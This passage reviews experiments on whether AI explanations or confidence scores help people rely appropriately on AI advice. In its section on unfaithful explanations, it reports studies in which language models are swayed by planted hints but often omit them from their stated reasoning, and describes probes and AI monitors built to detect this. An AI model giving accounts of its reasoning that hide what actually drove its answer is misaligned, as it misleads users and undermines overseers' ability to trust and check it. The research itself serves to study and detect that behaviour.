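- **One-sided:** highlighted words that most supported the AI's answer.
- **Two-sided:** highlighted words for the other answer as well.
- **Adaptive:** one-sided when the AI was confident, two-sided when it wasn't.

For the logic questions, the explanations were short arguments written by a person, because the researchers found no automated method that produced reasonable ones.

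On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw a one-sided explanation were right 88% of the time. On all three tasks, every group with AI help was more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but no type of explanation was significantly better than confidence alone on any task.

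With groups this large, the lack of a difference makes a large benefit very unlikely, at least for explanations of this kind on a task this easy. The published averages and spreads for the beer reviews imply that adding the highlighted words changed accuracy by between about −2.5 and +0.5 percentage points.

Two effects roughly cancelled out in the averages. On the beer reviews and logic questions, one-sided explanations made the AI's advice more persuasive whether or not it was right, so people were more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, when the AI was wrong, people with one-sided explanations did 5% better than people with confidence scores alone. Most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were ones that most people could spot, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants who saw these obvious errors learned to be wary.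 In a sample of written comments, 30% of participants on the book reviews said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% on the logic questions.

The researchers designed the adaptive version to prevent blind agreement. On the beer reviews, it explained both possible answers whenever the AI's confidence was below about 89%. This threshold was sensible, since the AI was right on 24 of the 25 reviews above it and only 18 of the 25 below. People agreed with the AI less often on the low-confidence reviews, but their overall accuracy didn't rise significantly. Since there were only two possible answers, this suggests that they rejected right answers as well as wrong ones.

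People's opinions of the displays didn't predict their accuracy well. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw adaptive explanations written by a person found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only confidence scores, yet the two groups were about equally accurate. Some people developed their own rules for using the scores, such as accepting any answer with more than 85% confidence. About as many people mentioned using the scores with explanations as without, so explanations didn't seem to distract people from the scores.

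Every group that saw an explanation also saw confidence scores, so the experiment measures what explanations add to scores, not which of the two is better. No group saw the recommendation alone, so the scores may account for much or little of the rise from 82% to 89% on the beer reviews. The experiment suggests that if a company already shows its users confidence scores, highlighting words won't make them more accurate. Highlights might still make users faster, since some participants said they used them to skim the reviews, but Bansal and colleagues compared the groups only on accuracy.

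### Visual puzzles and logic questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares explanations with confidence scores directly. It begins with visual puzzles in which people choose the missing panel in a grid of shapes from eight options. In a preliminary study, 27 people answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's choice, and a third time after seeing an explanation, either a heatmap or a written rationale. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's choice, while their confidence in their own answers went from 3.66 to 3.61 on a scale from 1 to 5. After they saw the explanation, their confidence rose to 3.81, but their accuracy did not improve (48.8%).

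The main puzzle experiment had 100 participants in five groups of 20. One group worked alone. The other four groups saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heatmap, or the probability the AI gave to each of the eight options. Cohen and colleagues selected ten puzzles for each display so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. A second experiment used LSAT questions with four options each, again with 20 people per group and an AI that was right on six of ten questions.

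| Task and display | Followed right answers | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic, answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic, explanation by AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic, explanation by expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

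(The 57.0% in the first row follows from the two figures beside it.)

On the puzzles, probabilities seem to have helped people catch many more errors than explanations did. Each group of 20 people saw 80 wrong answers from the AI, four per person. People who saw probabilities corrected 30 of them, and people who read explanations corrected 13. But the probability group also followed ten fewer of the AI's right answers, so overall it got seven more answers correct out of 200.

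The difference in error recovery wasn't statistically significant. The p-value of .055, just above the usual .05 threshold, comes from a test of all four groups with AI help, not just these two. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between any of the four groups, but all of them did far better than the people working alone, who got 24.6%. With 20 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, so it too could have missed a moderate effect.

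The explanations and probabilities also came from different AIs, a problem that a larger sample wouldn't have solved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose language model, wrote the explanations, while DCNet, a smaller network trained on this type of puzzle, produced the probabilities. The puzzles were chosen so that each AI gave six right and four wrong answers, which meant the groups didn't all solve the same ones. Different AIs also make different mistakes, and some mistakes are easier to notice than others. The gap in error recovery could therefore come from the displays, the AIs or the puzzles.

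The probabilities covered all eight options, so unlike a single confidence score, they also showed which answer the AI ranked second. People who doubted its first choice could take the second. On puzzles that people rarely solve unaided, this hint may help more than a warning that the AI is unsure.

Cohen and colleagues then calculated how accurate the decisions would have been if software had used the probabilities instead. Under this "selective automation", the AI's answer is used if its probability is more than ten percentage points above the runner-up's, and the person's answer is used otherwise. For the 20 people who had seen the probabilities, this rule would have given an accuracy of 69.5%, nine points more than those people achieved by themselves and more than the AI's 60%.

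The whole gain came from stopping people from overruling the AI when it was right. The rule kept 114 of the AI's 120 right answers, while the participants had kept 91. The rule corrected 25 of the AI's 80 wrong answers, while the participants had corrected 30. This fits the theoretical case for letting software apply the routing rule.

This result is only a calculation, since nobody worked under the rule. The participants' answers used in it came from people who had already seen the AI's suggestion and its probabilities. In a working system, people might see only the difficult puzzles, perhaps without a suggestion. The result also depends on which side of the ten-point threshold each of ten hand-picked puzzles fell, though Cohen and colleagues set that threshold before looking at how participants had performed.

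On the logic questions, people who read the AI's written explanations were right 72.5% of the time, significantly more than any other group, and they were the only group to beat the AI's own 60%. They followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, although they missed over half of its errors. People shown the AI's probabilities did no better than people shown only its answer. Readers can check a written argument against the text of a logic question much more easily than against a grid of shapes.

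However, the confidence scores in this experiment were poor. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, and the researchers obtained the probabilities by asking it how confident it was in each option. According to an earlier version of the paper, the model often gave its chosen answer a very high probability whether or not the answer was right. Such scores have little discrimination, so people could learn almost nothing from them. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a good explanation compares with a good confidence score.

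The explanations were also unusually thorough, because the prompt asked for a sentence or two on each of the four options, including those the AI hadn't chosen. When the AI picked a wrong answer, a reader could compare the comments and might find the one on the right answer more convincing. The expert explanations, which Cohen and colleagues took from the 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, did much less to improve accuracy, as in that earlier experiment.

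A smaller weakness is that the logic experiment had no group without AI help, so nobody knows whether 72.5% was complementary performance or whether these participants could have done as well alone. The paper also reports exactly the same test result for error recovery as for accuracy. Two different sets of data are unlikely to produce identical results, so one of the two is probably a copying mistake. The accuracy result is more believable because the separate comparisons between groups support it.

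An earlier version of the paper warned of a "persuasion paradox", in which fluent explanations make people more confident without making them more accurate, and called selective automation a promising direction. The current version treats selective automation as a benchmark and concludes that the best display depends on the task. This conclusion is easier to defend because written explanations produced the largest improvement of any display on the logic questions.

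### Larger experiments since 2024

More recent experiments have had more participants, but most show one type of information on top of another. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people accept or reject loan applications. One of the six groups had no AI. The other five saw the AI's recommendation, confidence and overall accuracy, and four of those also saw an explanation. The explanations were similar past applications, feature weights, an if-then rule, or counterfactuals showing what would have changed the decision.

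Cau and Spano predicted that feature weights would work best, but the weights didn't raise accuracy significantly at the study's strict threshold of .01 (p = .035). Counterfactuals narrowly missed it too (p = .015) but looked helpful in follow-up analyses, even though participants found them harder to understand than feature weights. The baseline was the group without AI, so even a clear gain wouldn't have shown that counterfactuals improve on showing confidence alone.

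The confidence scores in this experiment strongly influenced participants, whose odds of agreeing with the AI were more than three times as high when its confidence was high. But among the eight loans in the main session, the AI was right on only two of the four with high confidence and three of the four with low confidence, so participants who followed the scores relied on it more where it was less accurate. Cau and Spano had deliberately included extra errors to study over-reliance, which makes their experiment a poor guide to how explanations compare with useful confidence scores.

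*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design for fact-checking. An AI judged whether claims were true, and 208 people decided whether to use its verdict or do more research. Everyone saw how certain the AI was, as a percentage. One group got no explanation, a second read an explanation of the verdict, and a third read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, such as a conflict between two of its sources. All three groups could open the two documents the AI had based its verdict on.

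Participants overwhelmingly named these documents as the most useful information, whether or not they had an explanation and whether or not the AI was right. In early trials, people read the documents so closely that they neglected the AI, so Warren and colleagues changed the question and added a time limit to make them consider its advice. People with explanations used the documents less often, but went back to them when an explanation seemed thin or flawed. When people can settle a question by reading, giving them the source material may matter more than choosing between scores and explanations.

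The reverse experiment adds confidence information to an answer that already comes with reasons. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people written advice from GPT-4o, a language model, on LSAT questions and on estimating the number of beans in a jar. For one group, they highlighted the words the model was uncertain about. Of the three changes they tried, this affected reliance the least, and it lowered people's opinion of the advice. A plain warning to check the answer did better on the LSAT questions. But highlighted words are a weak substitute for a confidence score, because a model can be uncertain about the wording of a correct answer. Each participant also answered only two questions of each type, so the study doesn't show how people would respond after more practice.

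Experts may use explanations and confidence scores differently from the lay people in these experiments. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, watched 23 experienced quiz players compete in teams with AI partners. On some questions, a team gave an initial answer, saw suggestions from two AIs, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and then gave a final answer. The researchers used recordings of the discussions to identify what guided the teams when they revised their guesses. Agreement between the AIs accounted for 54.8% of these decisions, the players' own knowledge for 35.0%, explanations for 4.4% and confidence scores for 2.2%.

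In a study by Gor and colleagues, teams that followed the AIs' confidence scores were right only 52.3% of the time. Different people had built the AIs, so 90% from one didn't mean the same as 90% from another. Teams did better with explanations that cited specific clues in the question, which helped them abandon wrong answers 12% more often. In one round, an AI supported the team's own guess with 95% confidence, while another suggested a different answer with 80%. The players chose the second because its explanation cited the question itself, and they were right. The researchers didn't assign the displays at random, though, so teams may have done better with these explanations because the AIs that gave them were better.

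Only the income experiment and the two by Cohen and colleagues compared explanations alone with confidence scores alone. Their confidence-only groups had just 49 people in total: nine guessing incomes, 20 solving puzzles and 20 answering logic questions. Confidence scores usefully changed how much people relied on the AI when guessing incomes and may have helped people catch errors on the puzzles, but they didn't make people significantly more accurate at either task. On the logic questions, people were more accurate with explanations than with confidence scores, but those scores carried little information. Researchers would need about 64 people in each group to detect a moderate difference of half a standard deviation. They would also have to give every group the same cases and the same AI, with confidence scores that distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

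## Why explanations often fail to expose errors, and when they succeed

In most of the experiments that compared explanations with confidence scores, explanations did little to help people catch the AI's mistakes. An explanation can fail because it misdescribes how the AI reached its answer, because it makes a wrong answer more convincing, or because it distracts people from the case in front of them. On some tasks, though, explanations expose mistakes, mainly by making the answer easier to check.

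### Explanations that don't match the model

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the computation behind the answer, and it can sound sensible without being faithful. Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that unfaithful explanations can give users unjustified confidence and hide how a model fails.

Concern that explanations may misrepresent how a model reached its answer is older than today's language models. Feature weights often come from a separate method that approximates the model after it has produced its answer, and the approximation can be wrong. In 2019, Cynthia Rudin argued that researchers should use interpretable models for important decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Interpretable models are simple enough for people to follow directly, such as a short scoring formula. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner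 and Beam raised similar doubts about explanations in medical AI in 2021.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. To test whether this reasoning shows how they reached the answer, researchers add a hint to the question, such as a remark that the user favours option B. If the model then switches to B, the hint influenced it, and a faithful account would mention the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a study by Chen and colleagues of two models from early 2025, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had swayed it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful accounts were longer than the faithful ones, so an explanation that looks thorough may still be unfaithful.

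Young gave 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint to 12 models with published weights. When a hint changed a model's answer, the rate of acknowledgment ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models. Users may see fewer acknowledgments, because many products show only the final answer. A keyword count found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar gap. In 55.4% of 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the model, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer didn't. Keyword counts are crude, since a text can mention a hint without attributing the answer to it.

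Engineers can look for better evidence inside the model. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In predicting whether the model would use a hint, probes applied before it wrote any reasoning did as well as an AI monitor that read the whole text. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on similar internal signals to find where written reasoning becomes unfaithful. These research tools need access to the model's internals, so they don't help a doctor who has only the written rationale.

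### Explanations that persuade without informing

Even a faithful explanation can make people trust an answer for a bad reason. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which explanations with no useful content raised trust in a recommender system nearly as much as real ones. The paper compares this with an older finding that people more readily let someone use a photocopier when given an empty reason, such as needing to make copies.

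If people treat an explanation as a sign of competence, they may check less. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, 83% of participants without an explanation opened every document behind the AI's verdicts, compared with 55% to 57% of those who read explanations. People who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations more and the documents less. But the explanations didn't significantly increase how often people accepted wrong verdicts, so less checking doesn't always mean more over-reliance. Some participants used the explanations to find mistakes, and one wrote that reading them sometimes revealed "errors in the AI's logic".

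A persuasive explanation is most dangerous when the AI is wrong for a plausible reason. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) points out that feature weights can match a person's intuitions and so confirm what they already believe, or contradict those intuitions, and then the person may explain the difference away. Neither reaction depends on whether the AI's answer is right.

### Explanations that distract from the case

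Rudin's remedy would remove the problem of faithfulness, because people would see the model itself. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing the model also helps people notice its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. One version used only floor area and the number of bathrooms, adding $1,000 per square foot and $350,000 per bathroom. Another used eight facts about the apartment.

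The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some saw the formula and its prediction, some saw only the prediction, and some had no model. Hiding the formula didn't change its predictions, so any effect had to come from the display. People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the eight-fact model's predictions, even though following the predictions more closely would have made everyone more accurate.

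The researchers then showed everyone a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, however little they were worth in such a small home. People who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't (p = .003). A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to those in the rest of the country, produced the same result.

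Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people who were busy with the formula overlooked the strange layout. Another possible cause is that the first two experiments asked participants to guess the model's prediction before giving their own estimate. People who could see the formula guessed the model's high price fairly well, and may then have stuck to that number.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed this step. Half the participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula were again worse at correcting the price. With the warning, the formula made no significant difference. This supports the idea that the formula distracted people, though the researchers' term, "information overload", seems too strong for a display with just two weights. The term fits the eight-fact formula better,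 because people who saw that one made larger errors than the other groups even on ordinary apartments.

### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that over-reliance is partly a choice. People weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain. A simplified version of the argument assumes that a check always leads to the right answer. If the AI is right with probability a, a right answer is worth b and a check costs c, then checking is worthwhile only when:

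(1 − a) × b > c

If the AI is right 80% of the time and a correct answer earns 50 cents, checking the AI's answer is worth at most ten cents of effort. If a correct answer earns one cent, checking is worth at most a fifth of a cent. An explanation can make checking worthwhile by making it easier, but not if reading the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task.

To test this, the researchers asked people to find the true exit from a maze with four possible exits. They simulated an AI that was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot studies. Some participants saw only the AI's chosen exit, while others also saw a highlighted path to it. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could spot the mistake.

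In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted path made no notable difference to over-reliance on mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. On mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which are much harder to solve alone, the path reduced over-reliance and made people more accurate. The benefit disappeared when a list of steps ("left, up, right") replaced the path, because people had to match each word to the maze. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it followed the AI's wrong answers. With so few people, the true rate may not be zero.

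In a study with 114 people, paying 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze also reduced over-reliance. In the last study, 76 people could give up part of their pay to see an explanation. They gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted path than for a written explanation, and about 17 more on medium mazes than on small ones.

These experiments show that people's response to an explanation depends on how much effort it takes to use. The explanations were also unusually likely to expose errors, because every wrong answer came with a visible violation of the rules, such as a path through a wall. Heatmaps and feature weights rarely contain such a clear sign of error.

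### A checkable explanation and an uncheckable one

Fok and Weld argue that explanations lead to complementary performance, where the person and the AI together do better than either alone, only when they help the person verify the AI's answer. They compiled 29 results from earlier studies. In 21, the explanation didn't allow verification and the team didn't achieve complementary performance. In five, the explanation allowed verification and the team succeeded. In the other three, the team succeeded without a verifiable explanation, but teams also succeeded when people saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores.

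The match is impressive, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were known. They also classed the written arguments that Bansal and colleagues used for law-school questions as unverifiable. Yet the AI-written explanations that Cohen and colleagues tested on such questions did help, perhaps because they discussed every option. Fok and Weld had predicted something similar for the task of finding the nearest of three exits from a maze. They thought that showing a path to the AI's chosen exit wouldn't help much, but that showing the shortest path to each of the three exits would.

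Two of their examples show what verification involves. In one, someone asks an AI where Albert Einstein was born. It answers "Ulm" and highlights a sentence from a trusted source that says he was born there. The reader only has to confirm that the sentence is about Einstein's birth and names Ulm. The same source says his family moved to Munich in 1880. If the AI had answered "Munich" and highlighted that sentence, the reader would have seen that it was about a move, not a birth.

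In the other example, an AI wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the opening, where the reviewer praises the special effects and the theme. The reader can confirm that the highlighted words are in the review and are positive. But the reviewer goes on to complain about the characters and ends by calling the film terrible. The reader has to read the whole review to find out whether the praise outweighs the criticism, which is the original task. The highlights would have looked much the same if the review had been positive.

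An explanation therefore exposes errors only if it tends to look different when the AI is wrong. Suppose an AI answers 100 questions about facts and 100 about reviews, and gets 80 of each right. Suppose also that its explanations look convincing for 95% of right answers on both tasks, and for 90% of wrong answers about reviews but only 5% of wrong answers about facts.

| Task and explanation | AI right | AI wrong | Share right |
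|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, convincing | 76 | 1 | 99% |
| Facts, unconvincing | 4 | 19 | 17% |
| Reviews, convincing | 76 | 18 | 81% |
| Reviews, unconvincing | 4 | 2 | 67% |

Someone who looks up the answer whenever a factual explanation is unconvincing will catch 19 of the 20 errors. Reversing the AI's verdict whenever a review's highlights are unconvincing corrects two errors but overturns four right answers, leaving 78 correct instead of 80. When the highlights are convincing, the AI is only about one percentage point more likely to be right than it is overall.

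Faithfulness matters less here than it might seem. The sentence about Ulm proves the answer even if the model found the sentence after it had the answer. The highlights in the film review could be perfectly faithful and still mislead. Faithfulness does matter when an explanation reveals that a model works badly. Fok and Weld mention an AI that diagnoses lung cancer but highlights a mark outside the lung. The highlight is a good reason to distrust the AI if it shows what the model really used. Even then, the diagnosis could be right by luck, and the doctor would have to read the scan herself to find out.

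### Explanations that express doubt

If ordinary explanations give reasons for the AI's answer, designers could instead explain why it might be wrong. Warren and colleagues tried this in their fact-checking experiment, where one of the three groups read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty rather than of its verdict. The table shows how often each group chose to use the AI's verdict rather than do more research.

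| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 points |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 points |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 points |

People who read explanations of the AI's uncertainty accepted the fewest wrong verdicts but also the fewest right ones, and the differences between the groups weren't statistically significant. Some participants found these explanations contradictory and confusing. The explanations also had little chance of directing people to the errors, because the researchers had chosen the claims so that the AI was just as likely to be certain when it was wrong as when it was right. Explanations of a more informative certainty score might work better.

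Showing both sides of the argument, as Bansal and colleagues did for the AI's less confident answers, had similarly limited success.

A warning can still make people more careful in general. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 lay people to decide whether prisoners should get parole. In one condition, the AI's recommendations came with a display of its possible ethnic bias. Participants showed less ethnic and sex bias with this display than when they decided alone, and were slightly fairer than when they saw only the recommendations. But the researchers had generated the bias scores at random and balanced them across the recommendations, so the display seems to have made people more alert without showing them which recommendations to reject.

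### Answering before seeing the AI's advice

Another approach changes when people see an explanation. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the standard designs, people immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation, sometimes with a confidence score. The researchers compared these with three "cognitive forcing" designs, meant to make people think for themselves. In the first, people had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion. In the second, they had to wait 30 seconds for it, and in the third, they saw it only if they asked.

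| People who chose the right ingredient | No AI | Standard designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| On all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing people to think more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that they corrected, but they still did much worse on those questions than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed because people also rejected more good advice. Judging by the averages, their accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%. This trade-off could suit a hospital that employs a doctor mainly to catch rare and serious errors, but it wouldn't benefit a company that just wants as many correct answers as possible.

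We can't tell from the experiment whether answering first was what helped, because the three forcing designs didn't differ significantly. No group saw the AI's suggestions without explanations, so the bad advice itself may account for most of the fall from 49% to 8%. People who trusted the AI more and liked the system better tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a company choosing a design by user ratings could easily pick the one with which users catch fewer errors.

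The third apartment experiment provides some support for answering first. Its 1,000 participants estimated every price before they learned about the model, and those who later saw the formula were no worse at correcting its mistakes than those who did not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people may have noticed the odd layouts while making their own estimates. This evidence is weaker than the test of the warning message because it comes from comparing experiments that also differed in other ways.

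### What better design can and can't fix

Distraction seems fairly easy to fix, since a short warning was enough in the apartment experiment. Designers can also replace one-sided highlights with evidence on every option, and put the source next to the claim it supports. Faithfulness varies widely between language models, so low rates aren't inevitable. Young found that a model's family and training method predicted its faithfulness better than its size did. Persuasion is harder to remove, because even an empty explanation can raise trust, and making people think first takes effort and leads them to reject some good advice.

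Even perfectly designed explanations would have other limits. A complete and accurate account of how a model works doesn't establish that its answer is right, as the visible apartment formula showed. People also need enough knowledge to recognise a correct answer. Almost anyone can check a path through a maze, but a patient can't verify a diagnosis from even a clearly highlighted scan.

Some answers are impossible to verify at the time of the decision. Fok and Weld describe two loan applicants with identical records, one of whom later repays while the other defaults. The AI gives both the same prediction for the same reasons, so no explanation of those reasons could show which prediction is wrong. The lender can at best learn how likely such applicants are to repay, and a well-calibrated confidence score shows this more directly than an explanation does.

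## Experiments on how people use an AI's stated confidence

A lender who can't check an AI's prediction before deciding on a loan has to take its confidence score on trust. The score may be wrong, or she may misread it. Researchers have studied both problems by changing the scores and recording how people respond.

### When the confidence misleads

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. People chose an answer, saw a suggestion from a simulated AI, and could then change their answer. Each suggestion came with a statement that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident. The AI was right on half the puzzles, while people working alone in a pilot study had been right on only about 26%, so its advice was worth considering.

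On eight puzzles, the AI's confidence matched its correctness, because it was either right and highly confident or wrong and only slightly confident. On seven, it was wrong and highly confident or right and only slightly confident. On the other five, it was moderately confident.

| | Confidence matched correctness | Confidence didn't match |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in accuracy after seeing the advice | 20 points | 2 points |
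| Appropriate reliance | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Tendency to reject right advice | 0.54 | 6.29 |
| Usefulness of the advice, rated from 1 to 4 | 2.21 | 2.09 |

Appropriate reliance here mainly means the share of answers where people rejected wrong advice or used right advice to correct a mistake. It also includes cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, if the person became more confident in a right answer or less confident in a wrong one. The figure for rejecting right advice is above 1 when people who started with a wrong answer rejected the AI's right answer more often than they accepted it.

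Fregosi and colleagues call the first group of puzzles "calibrated", but the word usually means something weaker, since a perfectly calibrated AI can still be fairly confident in some wrong answers. On these eight puzzles, the AI was highly confident in every right answer and doubtful about every wrong one, so people could have judged it correctly every time by following its confidence. Real systems don't discriminate perfectly between right and wrong answers, so 20 points is closer to a best case than to what a company could expect from calibrating its AI.

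The AI expressed high confidence when it was right and low confidence when it was wrong on eight puzzles, and did the reverse on seven. Everyone in the experiment saw both kinds of puzzle in one session, so nobody worked with an AI that was calibrated in the usual sense. The results show that people accepted confident answers and discounted doubtful ones, which helped on the first group of puzzles and hurt on the second. Some of the gap between the groups may also come from the puzzles themselves, since the two groups contained different ones and everyone solved them in the same order.

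People's ratings of the advice depended more on how confident the AI sounded than on whether its confidence was justified. On average, they rated the usefulness of highly confident advice at 2.48 and slightly confident advice at 1.87, a much wider gap than the one between 2.21 and 2.09 in the table.

### Whether people notice a skewed score

In most real systems the distortion is subtler, and scores are somewhat too high or too low overall. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to say whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People alone were right about 65% of the time and the AI 70%. The AI's confidence scores averaged 70% for one group, 80% for a second and 60% for a third. After ten practice photos, people said whether they thought the AI was overconfident, underconfident or about right,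 and then judged 30 more photos.

When the AI's average stated confidence matched its accuracy, its advice raised people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points. When the scores were ten points too high on average, the gain was 7.2 points because people accepted more wrong advice. When they were ten points too low, the gain was 6.5 points because people rejected more correct advice.

Only 26% of participants with the overconfident AI recognised it as overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised it as underconfident. Both figures are below the 33% expected from guessing at random among the three options. Participants had little way to tell, because they hadn't learned which practice answers were right and could compare the AI only with their own guesses.

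In a second experiment, with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and made them confirm that they had understood. They also showed the right answer after each practice photo. This time 74% and 76% described the two miscalibrated AIs correctly, so about a quarter still got it wrong after being told.

Knowing about the skew didn't significantly improve people's decisions. People with the overconfident AI accepted wrong advice less often than before, but they also rejected right advice more often, and their gain in accuracy was 8.0 points instead of 7.2. People with the underconfident AI had learned that it was right more often than its scores implied, which is a reason to follow it more. Yet their trust in its predictions fell, and they followed it about as often as people who hadn't been told. They seem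 to have taken the inaccurate scores as a sign that the AI's answers were unreliable too.

### Learning to correct the score

Ten practice photos may be too few. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 people 50 practice rounds and showed them the right answer after each one. In each round, people watched coloured dots move for a second, saw which colour the AI picked as having the most dots and how confident it was, and judged whether the AI was right. The colours always had equal numbers of dots, so people could succeed only by working out what the confidence scores meant. The AI was right half the time. Each person saw one of four kinds of score.

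| Confidence scores | Accuracy in rounds 1–10 | Accuracy in rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when the AI was wrong) | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people did as well with inflated or deflated confidence scores as with standard ones, but reversed scores were harder. In the last 20 rounds, 44% of the people given reversed scores were still right no more than 60% of the time, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups.

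Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the person's own estimate of the chance that the AI is right, then:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

The number b is baseline trust, and w is how strongly the person responds to differences in the score. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 reads every score as stated. The average person started with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so they took high scores almost literally but read low ones as higher than stated. They read 90% as about 89%, 50% as about 65% and 10% as about 29%.

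After each round, the model compares v with the outcome, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and adjusts b and w in proportion to the error. If an answer with 90% confidence proves wrong, both fall. If an answer with 10% confidence proves right, b rises but w falls, because the low score was misleading. With inflated scores, b dropped from 0.62 to −1.9. People would have bet on the AI at any score above about 30% at the start, but needed about 66% by the end, not far from the ideal threshold of 75%.

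The people who failed to learn the reversed scores ended with w close to zero. They had come to ignore the scores rather than invert them as the successful learners did.

These results are encouraging for people who work with an overconfident AI, but the scores were far easier to learn from than real ones. Li and Steyvers's distributions imply a nearly perfect AUC of about 0.998, compared with about 0.79 for language models. Even the "standard" scores weren't calibrated in the usual sense, since an answer displayed with 60% confidence was right about 96% of the time. People in that group mostly learned that small differences in the score meant large differences in accuracy.

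People also had no opinion of their own about the dots to defend, unlike those who judged the city photographs, and they found out immediately whether the AI had been right. A radiologist may wait weeks for a biopsy result, and may never learn whether she was right to clear a scan. Without that feedback, people would probably be like Li and colleagues' first group, who could not tell that anything was wrong.

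### When the AI is much better or worse than the person

If people use confidence scores imperfectly, the effect of showing them may depend on the AI's accuracy. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023), 135 people sorted blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle or oven. Each person worked with one of three AIs, whose accuracy was well below, about equal to or above that of humans. Half the people saw only the AI's first choice. The others saw all the categories it rated as possible, with darker green showing higher confidence.

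With the best AI, the display raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14%. With the worst, it lowered them by 23%, and with the middle one it made no significant difference. These are changes in odds, so the changes in accuracy are smaller. Someone who would otherwise be right 80% of the time would be right about 82% of the time with the best AI's display and about 75% with the worst's.

The display also led people using the best AI to change their first answer less often. They were still more accurate, which suggests they had become more selective about when to follow the AI. With the worst AI, the display led people to change their answers more often, which made them less accurate.

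Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that the least accurate AI did harm because its scores were also the worst calibrated. Their experiment can't separate the effects of accuracy and calibration, since both rose together across the three AIs. The green shading expressed confidence but also pointed people to the AI's second and third choices, which gave them more wrong answers to be tempted by when the AI was poor. The statistics may also overstate how certain the results are, because the analysis seems to treat each person's 192 answers as if they came from different people.

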